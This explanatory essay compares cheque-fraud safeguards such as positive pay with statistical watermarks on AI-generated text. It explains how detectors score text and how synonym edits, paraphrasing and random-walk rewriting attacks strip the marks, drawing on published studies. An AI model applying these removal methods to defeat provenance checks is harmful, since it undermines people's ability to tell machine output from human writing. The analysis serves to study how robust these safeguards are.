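Automation had a larger effect on checking, making a new check against records possible and an old one rarer. The bank's computer now had each cheque's number and could compare it with a list at almost no cost. This was a better check than comparing signatures, the oldest method, but automation also removed many of the clerks who did that. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that processes cheques by machine need not examine each one by eye, provided it follows its own procedures and they don't depart unreasonably from general banking practice. Banks came to reserve signature comparison for large or suspicious cheques.

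### What positive pay catches

Positive pay uses the cheque number to check each cheque against the company's list of issued cheques before the bank finally pays it. In effect, the company sends the bank its counterfoils in advance. Many banks already offered companies a reconciliation service that made the same comparison after payment, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's 1994 report, many provided positive pay as part of this service.

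Suppose a firm issues cheque 1042 for £500 to A, and sends the bank a file with those details the same day. When a cheque arrives, the bank's computer looks for its number in the file, confirms that the bank hasn't already paid it, and compares the amount with the one in the file. If the cheque fails any of these tests, the bank asks the firm whether to pay, and the firm must answer by a deadline. A fuller version adds payee matching, in which software also reads the payee's name on the cheque and compares it with the file.

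| What arrives at the bank | Number and amount only | With payee matching |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfeit with a new number, 2317 | Caught | Caught |
| Cheque 1042, raised to £5,000 | Caught | Caught |
| Cheque 1042 for £500, with the payee changed to B | Paid | Caught, if the software reads the name correctly |
| A perfect duplicate of cheque 1042 | Paid if it arrives before the original | Paid if it arrives before the original |
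| A stolen blank, 1043, with a forged signature | Caught | Caught |
| The genuine cheque 1042, paid into a false account in A's name | Paid | Paid |

The list's main advantage is that it helps banks detect forgeries that security features cannot expose. For example, a bank queries a cheque written on a stolen blank because the firm never listed it.

A duplicate is harder to catch, because the list shows that the bank should pay only one cheque numbered 1042, but not which piece of paper is real. If the forger's copy arrives first, the bank pays it and then queries the original when A deposits it. The firm soon learns that something has gone wrong, but by then the forger may have withdrawn the money. But to profit from a perfect duplicate, he also has to pass himself off as A.

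Positive pay also depends on whoever sends the list being honest and punctual. A dishonest bookkeeper who can add entries can get a false cheque through, and a forgetful one will cause the bank to query genuine cheques. A grocery store that cashes a counterfeit payroll cheque can still lose the money, because it has already handed over the cash by the time the bank refuses the cheque.

### Clearing without the paper

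The US Check 21 Act, in force since October 2004, let banks stop moving paper cheques around the country by giving a printed copy made from a scan, called a substitute cheque, the same legal standing as the original. A collecting bank could keep the paper and send an image, and the bank at the other end could print a substitute if somebody needed one. Britain moved to image clearing between 2017 and 2019.

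The paying bank now usually sees an image of the cheque rather than the paper, so most paper features can't help it. An image cannot show a paper watermark, and it flattens embossing and torn fibres. American banks commonly exchange black-and-white images at about 200 dots per inch. That resolution is too coarse for microprinting, and the pale tints of safety paper are often lost in black and white. The signature, handwriting and numbers survive, but all are fairly easy to copy.

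The collecting bank could still examine the original if a customer brought it to a counter. But thieves prefer cash machines and phone deposits, according to *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*, an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. FinCEN also notes that poorly made counterfeits often have the wrong paper and the wrong security features. A teller might have spotted some of these counterfeits, so remote deposit may have removed some of the protection that security features still gave.

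Imaging also made it harder to settle which bank should bear a loss. In the United States, the paying bank usually bears the loss from a counterfeit cheque and the collecting bank the loss from an altered one, but the two can look identical in a scan. If the original has been destroyed, nobody can examine it for traces of bleach. Since 2019 a Federal Reserve rule has required banks to presume alteration in such disputes unless one of them can show otherwise.

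Phone deposits also made a new fraud easy. The depositor keeps the paper cheque, so he can photograph it for one bank and then cash it at another. The bank the cheque is drawn on can catch this fraud from its records, because the same cheque number arrives twice.

### The American wave of mail theft

American cheque fraud rose steeply after 2020, largely because thieves were stealing cheques from the post. FinCEN reports that the US Postal Inspection Service received 299,020 complaints of mail theft in the year to February 2021, 161% more than the year before. Thieves also robbed 412 postal carriers on duty between October 2021 and October 2022. Pandemic relief cheques seem to have attracted the thieves at first. Thomson Reuters reports that they turned to cheques of all kinds when the relief ended, and that business cheques were the most valuable because the accounts often held more money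 and the victim might take longer to notice the theft.

Many of the thieves "washed" the cheques, the modern name for the chemical erasure that safety paper was meant to expose.

American banks must report suspected crimes to FinCEN. Reports of possible cheque fraud rose from about 350,000 in 2021 to 680,000 in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters. Witchey (2026), in *What 2025 SAR Data Reveals About Fraud Across Payment Systems*, gives 475,878 cheque reports for 2025, which is 8.7% fewer than in 2024 but 119% more than in 2020. OrboGraph's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Trends for Depository Institutions* (2026) has 446,216 for 2025, a fall of 7.4%. The two must have selected the data differently, and neither total is safe to compare with the 680,000, but they agree that reports fell slightly last year. (Witchey also prints exactly the same total for card fraud as for electronic bank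 transfers, so at least one of those is probably a slip.)

It's less clear that fraud itself fell. A report records a suspicion, and the bank may have refused to pay the cheque. OrboGraph, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, asks whether banks have become more selective in what they report, and says that many still see attempts increasing. PYMNTS's undated article *Lawmakers Zero In on Check Fraud Crisis* cites a Federal Reserve survey in which the number of institutions losing money to cheque fraud grew by 10% in a year.

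The best evidence on how thieves use stolen cheques comes from FinCEN's study of 15,417 reports that banks and other firms linked to mail theft between February and August 2023. The reports covered about $688 million in actual and attempted transactions, with a median of $14,215 per report. FinCEN's staff read some of the reports and found that thieves had altered the cheque in about 44% of cases, used it as a model for counterfeits in 26%, and fraudulently signed it in 20%. When thieves altered a cheque, they changed the payee more often than the amount.

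### Did the checks fail, or did nobody use them?

Positive pay with payee matching should catch most of the altered cheques and most of the counterfeits, which together made up about 70% of FinCEN's cases. The cheaper version would do noticeably worse, because it ignores the payee's name, which thieves changed most often. *Check fraud is rising. Here’s how businesses can protect themselves* (Marks, 2026) describes business clients, two of whom suffered these kinds of fraud. A thief stole one client's cheque from the post and changed both the payee and the amount. Somebody else obtained a copy of the other client's cheque and made counterfeits from it. Marks recommends positive pay to small firms for this reason.

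Banks sell positive pay mainly to businesses, so households rarely have it. When a thief washes a household's cheque, the bank can check the signature, number and balance, but the signature is genuine, the number is plausible and the balance may well be large enough. The bank has no record of the payee or amount the drawer originally wrote, so it cannot run the better check that positive pay allows.

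FinCEN found a fraud that the better check would miss. Some thieves left the cheque unaltered and opened an account, usually online, in the payee's name or a very similar one. Every detail of the cheque then matches the drawer's list. The fraud succeeds because the collecting bank accepts a false identity, which a better list of cheques would not prevent.

Surveys of companies offer a rough test of whether criminals have moved towards less protected victims. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026), 58% of organisations reported attempted or actual cheque fraud in 2025, and the share has gradually fallen over ten years. Reports to FinCEN, however, more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. We would expect this pattern if thieves were turning to households and small firms, but the association thinks the recent decline is probably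 due to companies writing fewer cheques. Its 465 respondents were also mostly from very large organisations, 59% of them with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, so the survey can't show much about households and small firms.

In Britain, by contrast, cheque fraud losses fell. UK Finance recorded losses of £13.7 million in 2016, a peak of £53.6 million in 2019 and £4.1 million in 2025. Banks also stopped £107.4 million of attempted fraud in 2025. If we add that to the losses, to match the American practice of counting attempts, the British total for the year is still far below the American total for six months of mail theft alone. The United States has about five times as many people, but that explains only part of the gap.

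Better checking may explain some of the rest, but British results haven't improved steadily. The share of attempted fraud that banks stopped, by value, fell from 95% in 2020 to 69% in 2023, then rose to 96% in 2025. A few very large attempts could cause swings like that without any change in how banks check. Counterfeits and alterations roughly halved in 2025, but cases of stolen cheques with forged signatures rose by 45%.

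Cheque use has fallen in both countries, so changes in total fraud don't show how the risk to each cheque has changed. British cases fell by about three-quarters between 2016 and 2025, but cheque use also fell steeply, so the risk to any one cheque may have changed much less. Americans wrote about 50 billion cheques a year in the early 1990s and about 11 billion in 2021, so a doubling of fraud reports since 2020 probably means that the rate per cheque has more than doubled. The remaining cheques are also good targets because they are large on average. They made up roughly 5% of American noncash payments in 2021 but 21% of their value (Bowman, 2025, *Statement on the Request for Information and Comment*).

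### Why people kept writing cheques

Step 2 is also a claim about causes, and the dates count against it. A software executive told The Christian Science Monitor in 1994 that positive pay was "widely available but not widely used". Americans were then writing those 50 billion cheques a year, so positive pay can't have been what kept cheques popular. The older checks of balance and signature are a more likely cause, since few bankers would have paid strangers on written orders without them.

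The rules on who bears losses probably mattered too. A household that loses money to a washed cheque can usually get it back from a bank, so it can go on writing cheques even though it has no way to check them. Cheques are also convenient. An executive quoted by PYMNTS points out that the sender needs only the payee's name, a postal address and the amount. In the survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 68% of companies said they paid suppliers by cheque because the suppliers required it.

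So it is easier to defend a weaker version of step 2, that record checks helped to keep losses at a level banks were willing to bear. That willingness may have limits. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve asked the public about major changes to its cheque-clearing services, noting that cheque use had declined, fraud had risen and the equipment needed substantial investment (Federal Reserve, 2025). Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, refused to support the request because it seemed to favour ending those services while people and businesses still relied on cheques.

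## How statistical watermarks work and what editing does to them

A bank that offers positive pay checks cheques against a list of those its customer issued. A company that checks text for a watermark usually has no such list of what its model wrote. It uses only the passage and the detector key to calculate how likely an unmarked passage would be to match the key at least as well by chance. Editing the passage changes that probability by an amount we can roughly estimate.

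### Replacing the random draw

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. In an example from Anthropic, the text so far is "The weather today was cold and…", and either "grey" or "overcast" would fit. Suppose the model gives "grey" 60% and "overcast" 40%. The software then picks one at random with those odds.

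A watermark replaces the random numbers used to draw each word. A mathematical function computes the replacements from the key and the last few words, and they look random to anyone without the key. The same key and words always produce the same numbers, so the company can recalculate them later and check whether the text follows them.

The French AI company Mistral explains statistical watermarks with coin tosses in *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026). Someone who generates a string of heads and tails from a secret number can use the number to reproduce the string. A real coin would match 12 given tosses only once in 4,096 attempts, so a match is good evidence that the tosses came from the secret number.

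On average, a word of text gives weaker evidence than a coin toss. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, it will almost certainly write that word whatever the key's numbers are. The detector therefore has to add up many slight agreements between the text and the key.

### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the "green list", the easiest method to follow. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into green words and red words, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. The division changes with the preceding word, so "grey" may be green after "and" but red after "the". Someone who writes without the key will use green words only as often as expected by chance.

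The detector counts them. If it tests n words, finds G green ones, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the score is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what we'd expect by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies in unmarked text.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-word passage will contain 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 125, then z = 25/7.1, or about 3.5. Only about one unmarked passage in 5,000 would score that high.

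Whether 3.5 counts as a detection depends on the threshold. It is below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues give as an example, which unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. It is above a threshold of 2.33, which unmarked text passes about once in 100. A detection rate therefore means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

Shorter passages need a larger share of green words to reach the same score. To score 4, a 200-word passage needs 129 green words, or about 65%, while a 50-word passage needs 40, or 80%. A 16-word passage can reach 4 only if every word is green.

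### Watermarks that leave the odds alone

A green list changes the model's odds, which may make the writing slightly worse. Most companies have chosen "distortion-free" methods, meaning that each word's probability is unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Xiang Li, first author of the technical report on OpenAI's watermark, gave China Science Daily an example (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average is still 50%. But the company uses a particular key, and a detector with that key can look for the tilt.

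One distortion-free method, called Gumbel-max, gives each candidate word a keyed number R between 0 and 1 and picks the word with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.7. The results are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the software writes "overcast". Over many draws, it picks "grey" 60% of the time.

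To check a passage, the detector recalculates R for each word and adds up the values of −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, each word contributes 1 on average. "Overcast" contributes 1.2 here. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives an exact formula for how often unmarked text would reach any given total, so a company can choose its false-positive rate in advance.

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Claude's watermark adapts, chooses each word by a tournament instead. Suppose the model draws eight candidates for the next word using its normal odds, so a likely word may appear several times. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score for each round. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, settling ties at random. The word left after three rounds goes into the text. *Vaporizer*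 (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) explains that the detector recalculates the scores of the words in a passage and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 and marked text a little more.

Some text carries little watermark because the model had little choice of words. In the tournament, all eight candidates after "2 + 2 =" are probably "4", so "4" wins whatever the key is. Entropy measures how much choice the model had, and Sander and colleagues show that the expected strength of a Gumbel-max mark grows with the entropy of the text. Essays therefore carry a stronger mark than proofs or computer code. According to Anthropic, if somebody asks Claude only to correct the punctuation in an essay, there may be too few corrections for the mark to be detected.

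With Gumbel-max, the key and the prompt together determine the answer, so a user who asks for a second version gets the first one again. If the same few words recur within an answer, the model may also get stuck in a loop. TextSeal avoids this by switching at random between two keys. OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves some of the draw to ordinary chance and uses entropy to measure and limit how much randomness the watermark removes, although keeping more randomness generally weakens the watermark.

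### Changing a quarter of the words

If an editor replaces 50 randomly chosen words in the earlier 200-word passage, which had 125 green words, each replacement has a 50% chance of being green. On average, the replacements therefore add nothing to the excess.

Editing a word can also change the scores of words the editor left alone. If the green list depends on the preceding word, a word keeps its score only if both it and the word before it are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, so the excess of 25 green words falls to about 14, and z falls from 3.5 to about 2.0. If each score depends on a word and the four before it, all five must be unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75⁵, or 24%, and z falls to about 0.8. Roughly one in five unmarked passages would score at least that high.

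A longer passage can make up for the loss, but z grows only with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as many words.

| Each score depends on | Signal left | Expected z for 200 words | Length needed for z = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 75% | 2.7 | about 360 words |
| The word and the one before | 56% | 2.0 | about 630 words |
| The word and the four before | 24% | 0.8 | about 3,550 words |

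The first row describes Unigram, which uses the same green list throughout. It survives editing best, but a longer window of preceding words reduces the repetition described above. With a short window, the same words come up more often and produce the same keyed numbers. Sander and colleagues treat repeats as rare once the window is at least three tokens long.

The z scores in this calculation are averages, and individual passages vary by about one unit either way. If the average is 2.0, a little over a third of passages will still exceed the 1% threshold of 2.33. The calculation assumes that editors replace words one for one, but real editors also add and delete them. It also treats each word as a single token.

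More importantly, it assumes that the changes are scattered, but people often rewrite one paragraph and leave the rest. If the 150 unchanged words form a single block, a detector that tests only that block will find a z of about 3.1, however many preceding words each score depends on.

The calculation also assumes that every word carries an equal share of the signal, which probably makes the watermark seem harder to remove than it is. The signal is strongest where the model had several good options, which is also where an editor can most easily find a synonym. An editor is unlikely to replace "Mathematica" in the title of Newton's book, but that word carries no signal because the model had no good alternative.

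Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reason to be more optimistic because they considered longer texts, and a mark can survive in a long report after an edit that would remove it from an email. In their example, an adversary changes 200 words of a 1,000-word passage. In the best case for the detector, all 1,000 words start green. Each change can spoil at most two scores, so at least 600 green words remain and z is at least 6.3. Real marked text isn't entirely green, but if 62.5% of the words were green, as in the earlier example, changing 200 at random would still leave z at about 5.

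### The text watermarks now in use

Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark in August 2026 and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. It has since added the watermark to older models, and the watermarked models now range from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control the randomness of the model's word choices. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it, but its explanation includes no figures for either.

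OpenAI took a narrower approach. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 5 October the company promised to add textGrain to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its API can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default. A ChatGPT user outside the EU therefore gets unmarked text without editing anything.

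Meta's researchers have published TextSeal with its code. Its most useful addition is a search for marked stretches, instead of scoring only the whole document. If somebody pastes the 200-word passage into a 2,000-word essay, the excess over the whole essay is still 25 green words, but the standard deviation rises to about 22 and z falls to 1.1. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal still detected the watermark with high confidence when the marked text made up about a tenth of the total. A successor, *TextSeal2* (2026), followed in October.

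Mistral published its own method on 2 December. In its tests on 256-token passages, the detector found 91–95% of marked responses at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than OpenAI's 1%.

It is hard to say which of these is best. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Mistral found that its own method beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. These comparisons call for the same caution as Carvalho's 1904 judgments of safety papers, which he made while he had his own to sell. The companies do at least publish measurements, and where they also publish the code, a rival can repeat them.

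### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's tests are the most informative about how a watermark performs in everyday use, because they include editing. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that text watermarking and detection are early technologies with significant limitations.

Rijo reports that, with a false-positive target of 1%, the detector identified the watermark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words). At 400 tokens, the rate rose to about 95%. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, as we'd expect from the lower entropy of that text.

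The editing test used 400-token passages. According to 樊, the detector found 92% of them before editing, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced. The 80% figure that often appears beside the 17% is for shorter passages, so it is not the starting point for this drop. The detector would presumably find even fewer of those shorter passages after the same edits.

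The simple model from the worked example comes close to these results. If z varies by about one unit between passages, finding 92% of them at a 1% false-positive rate implies an average z of about 3.7. If each score depends on three tokens, the model predicts that the detector will find 65% of passages after a tenth of the words change and 23% after a quarter change. With four tokens, it predicts 55% and 13%. This suggests that scores depending on neighbouring words can explain most of the steep fall, without any special weakness in OpenAI's design. It doesn't show how many earlier tokens textGrain uses.

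Li concludes that textGrain mainly catches people who copy AI text and spread it unchanged. He also warns that settings tuned for English won't carry over directly to Chinese.

### Paraphrase and translation

Replacing scattered words is a fairly clumsy way to edit. Ng and colleagues compared it with other changes, using texts generated from 100 prompts, and report average z scores for Unigram, the version with a fixed green list.

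| Change to the text | Average z |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Some neighbouring words swapped | 7.3 |
| Translated into another language and back | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| Up to 10% of words deleted | 6.1 |
| Up to 30% of words replaced with synonyms | 5.5 |
| Paraphrased by the stronger of two neural paraphrasers | 0.9 |
| Never marked | −0.5 |

The synonym result is close to what the simple model predicts. Each score depends on one word, so replacing 30% of the words should leave z at about 70% of 8.4, or 5.9. The model is less accurate for deletion. Deleting a tenth of the words should lower z only to about 8, but Ng and colleagues measured 6.1.

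The study counts a removal as successful only if z falls below zero, and even the stronger paraphraser achieved that just 23% of the time. This standard greatly overstates how well the watermark survived. More than a third of texts that never had a watermark probably score above zero too, so a perfect removal would often count as a failure. The highest score among the paraphrased texts was 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed all of them.

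Synonym replacement raised the average number of grammatical errors from about 3 to 31 per text, which a teacher would notice. The stronger paraphraser changed the meaning somewhat but left almost no errors, so poor writing didn't give its texts away either.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether a watermark could serve as evidence in an American court. They tested an ordinary green list and Unigram on text from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and SynthID-Text on text from the larger Gemma-2-9b-it. They also used the Qwen model to paraphrase the text. They kept 846 paraphrases after discarding those that strayed too far from the original meaning or changed too little.

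Their main result is that paraphrasing removed 100% of the detected marks for the two green-list methods and 98.3% for SynthID-Text. But only 200 of the 846 rewrites started from a text whose mark a detector had found. The percentages are based on those 200, which came from just 20 original texts. Before any paraphrasing, the detectors had missed 70% of the texts marked with the ordinary green list, 83% of those marked with Unigram and 80% of those marked with SynthID-Text.

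The miss rates are high mostly because the texts were only 50 tokens long. The green-list detectors used a threshold of 4, so if half the vocabulary was green, a text needed 40 green tokens out of 50 to be flagged as watermarked. Many of the flagged texts probably only just reached the threshold, and a small change would be enough to drop them below it. The study is good evidence that watermarks are nearly useless on a short paragraph, but it provides little evidence about how they perform on an essay.

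Tamim and Khan also tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, though they acknowledge that Google's own system may perform differently. The open-source version flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of unmarked human writing (5.4%) as watermarked. The two green-list detectors flagged none of 237.

A larger study by Liang and colleagues (2025), which Tamim and Khan summarise, tested ten watermarking methods on three models. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% on unedited text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every method. The results also depended heavily on the model. Under the same attack, the detector for an ordinary green list found 85.8% of marked texts from one model and 33.4% from another, so a rate measured on one company's model may not hold for another's.

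Paraphrasers tend to leave some short runs of the original words, and in a long enough document these may add up to a detectable signal. Designers could also tie the mark to meaning instead of individual words. Sander and colleagues expect such marks to be more robust, but left them out of their comparison because the marks need an additional model and are harder to deploy. There is also an impossibility theorem on whether any design could survive every rewrite.

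Present watermarks compare fairly poorly with safety paper. Repairing a bleached cheque took a forger skill and patience. Removing a text watermark can be done by asking another program to reword the text, and people do this for ordinary reasons without knowing the text is watermarked. Measured by the effort needed to remove it, the watermark is weak against anyone who rewrites the text and much stronger against anyone who only copies and pastes it, just as safety paper seems mainly to have discouraged amateurs.

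### Pictures and sound

A picture has no sequence of word choices, so image watermarks work differently. Developers typically train two neural networks together: an encoder, which makes small changes to the colours across the picture, and a detector, which learns to recognise them. During training they also damage the marked pictures, for example by compressing or cropping them, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives. A picture contains far more data than a paragraph, and most of it can change slightly without anybody noticing, so the encoder has plenty of room to repeat the signal.

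A trained detector usually doesn't use a simple formula like z, so its developers have to estimate its false-positive rate by running it on many unmarked pictures.

In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's image watermark, also called SynthID, to pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It was already attaching C2PA provenance records, which are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes the watermark as a second layer that makes provenance more resilient. The watermark is in the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on the file's metadata. OpenAI's guidance for customers on the AI Act also lists SynthID for audio.

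The image watermark can fail too. OpenAI's help page *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* warns that compression, cropping, noise, editing and format conversion can degrade it. Several of these happen routinely when people share pictures online. The page also warns that an audio clip may be too short or too heavily modified for detection. It doesn't give a failure rate for each kind of change, so we can't compare the image watermark with textGrain's 17%.

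## Is the removal of a watermark bound to succeed?

Forgers beat most of the cheque's safeguards, but the record doesn't show that they were bound to, and nobody seems to have altered an amount written by the shredding Protectograph. The evidence on AI watermarks includes a mathematical proof that an attacker can remove any watermark if certain conditions hold. Those conditions are disputed, and the proof doesn't establish how long removal will take. In experiments, attackers have removed watermarks easily by having another program reword the text, but have found it surprisingly hard to remove them by making many small edits while preserving quality.

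### The proof and its assumptions

The proof in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) is about "strong" watermarks, meaning those that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without making the output significantly worse. A "weak" watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words.

An attacker removing a watermark doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. In the talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023), who co-wrote the proof, describes a student who wants an A and doesn't care about the particular essay ChatGPT wrote. Any essay without the watermark that would get the same grade will do. A forger who raised the amount on a cheque had much less freedom, because the result still had to pass as the cheque the drawer had signed.

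The proof makes three assumptions about the attacker.

1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether an edited answer is at least as good as the original. They could ask the watermarked model itself to grade it.
2. The attacker can make small changes that sometimes keep the quality, for example by blanking out a few words and having a small open model fill the gap. Most changes can fail, provided the chance of success isn't negligible.
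3. A series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other answer that is good enough, without getting stuck in a fixed cycle.

The attacker repeatedly makes a random change to the text, keeping it if the quality holds up and undoing it otherwise. Mathematicians call this a random walk. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the original, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on how it was first arranged. The original text was the attacker's only connection to the detector key, so the detector will then flag the new text only as often as it flags unmarked text.

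This is why the result covers every scheme that meets the assumptions, including ones nobody has invented yet. The attacker doesn't use the key or need to know which method the company chose. A designer could make the attack fail more often by accepting more false positives, but that would make the detector useless.

In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the false-positive rate. If f is 10%, that is 45%. The probability is halved because this version assumes that good answers are connected only at or above the model's median quality, so its guarantee covers only the better half of starting texts. If the assumption holds for nearly all starting texts, the probability approaches 1 − f, or 90% in this example.

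The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Zhang and colleagues point out that a watermark needs many good answers to choose from, so wherever a company can add a watermark, a walk should also have many good answers to move between. But having many good answers doesn't guarantee that small edits connect them. Even if they are connected, the number of edits needed depends on how quickly the walk becomes independent of its starting point. The theorem takes that speed as given, so the number could be in the hundreds or impractically large.

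### Testing the attack

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token texts from Llama 2, a small open model. The average z score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for an ordinary green list, and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack and rated the originals only slightly better. Because 1.6 is an average and barely below the 5% threshold of 1.645, a detector would presumably still have caught some of the green-list texts.

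They also attacked a method from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023). Its detector lines up the text with a long sequence of secret numbers, so changing one word doesn't spoil the scores of its neighbours. The watermark was still detectable in 35-token passages after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens, but the random walk reduced its average score from 3.5 to 0.7. Surviving heavy random editing is therefore little guarantee that a watermark will survive an attacker who keeps editing and checking.

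The walk also produced better text than the attacker's editing model could write. When that model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions more severely. The researchers used 270 watermarked texts from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The watermarks were a green list and two methods that take account of meaning, SIR and Adaptive. The researchers edited the texts in seven ways, from replacing single words for 1,000 steps to rewording the whole document up to 100 times.

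To test whether the walk's result still depended on its starting point, researchers gave Llama, a language model, an edited text and two possible originals, and asked which one it came from. Llama failed in 53 of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved those. All the edited texts therefore kept traces of their origin, which is good evidence that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to walks of this length.

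Many of these texts lost the watermark while remaining traceable to the original, so traceability isn't evidence that the mark survived. An essay can keep its argument and examples after losing most of the word choices that carried the mark. The walk only has to reach some unmarked text of similar quality, which may be close to where it started. This also weakens the paper's other objection that good texts may form separate "islands" which small edits can't connect without passing through bad versions. An attacker who finds an unmarked text on the first island has no reason to leave it.

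The researchers then tested automated judges on 795 edited texts that people had already assessed. The best, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77%. The paper's abstract calls this accuracy, but F1 combines two kinds of error and is not exactly the share of correct answers. That judge was too expensive to use at every step, so the attacks used one that scored 70%.

On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. Volunteers reviewed up to 20 of these texts for each combination of watermark and editing method, and judged about 60% of them worse than the original. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the success rate at about 10%.

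An attacker could probably do better than 10%. That average gives equal weight to all 21 combinations, including some that never worked, whereas a sensible attacker would use the most effective editing method. After human review, the best method succeeded 18% of the time against Adaptive, 23% against the green list and 49% against SIR. These rates are rough because the volunteers reviewed so few texts. The attack could also be slow, since one method of rewording took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

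### Would today's models do better?

The judges in these experiments are now well behind the best models. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledged that cheap reasoning models might judge well enough to sustain the attack, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with 2026 models.

Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, expected progress to favour the attacker, because more capable models are better judges and editors but don't make watermarks easier to embed. The judge can be a watermarked model, since a grade or a "yes" is too short to carry a watermark. An attacker could therefore use the best commercial model to judge the edits and a weak, unwatermarked one to make them.

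A better judge alone might not raise the 10% much. When the researchers replaced single words in texts marked with SIR, the watermark disappeared from 58% of them, but only 3% were successes after human review. A perfect judge would have rejected many of the damaging edits along the way, leaving better texts but perhaps more of them still marked. The attacker probably also needs a better editor to remove more marks without losing quality.

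However, an attacker who has a good enough editing model without a watermark doesn't need a random walk. They can ask it to paraphrase the whole text once, which already removed most watermarks in several of the studies in the previous section. Stronger models therefore weaken the Sandcastles reply mainly by making the slow attack it tested unnecessary.

### A mark that is hard to remove from a model

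Christ, Gunn and colleagues give a proof in the other direction in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, for a model that anyone can download. Users of such a model can delete the code that adds an ordinary watermark, so Christ, Gunn and colleagues put the mark in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They raise or lower the model's built-in preference for each token in its vocabulary by a small random amount. The list of these amounts is the detector key. To check a text, the detector adds up the amounts for the different tokens in it. The total should be close to zero if the text is unmarked.

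To remove the mark, an attacker has to reverse thousands of small changes to the model's weights without knowing which weights went up and which went down. Random changes mostly miss the right combination. If the vocabulary has n tokens, adding the mark changes the weights by an amount proportional to √n, but removing it requires a change proportional to about n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the change needed to remove the mark is roughly 57 times larger, ignoring constant factors, and should ruin the model. In tests on two small models, the strongest attack had to reduce the quality score to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%.

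The proof doesn't protect the mark from every attacker with a weaker model. It assumes that the attacker's best guess about the original model is the marked version, and that the attacker has no useful information about the direction of the changes. An attacker with a weaker model and a copy of an earlier, unmarked release would break that assumption. The proof for detection from text also covers only attackers who change the same set of preferences.

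The two proofs are compatible because they concern different attacks. Christ and colleagues make it hard to turn a marked model into a good unmarked one. They don't prevent anyone from having another program reword the model's output, and they accept that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any watermark.

### Goedecke's simpler argument

In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without the mathematics. He argues that the mark consists of word choices, so rewording the text removes it, and even a tiny model on the user's own computer can do that. He adds that people will be able to keep adjusting a text until a public detector finds nothing, and that EU rules will make companies publish methods that depend on secrecy. He thinks images are easier to protect because a mark can be hidden in their noise.

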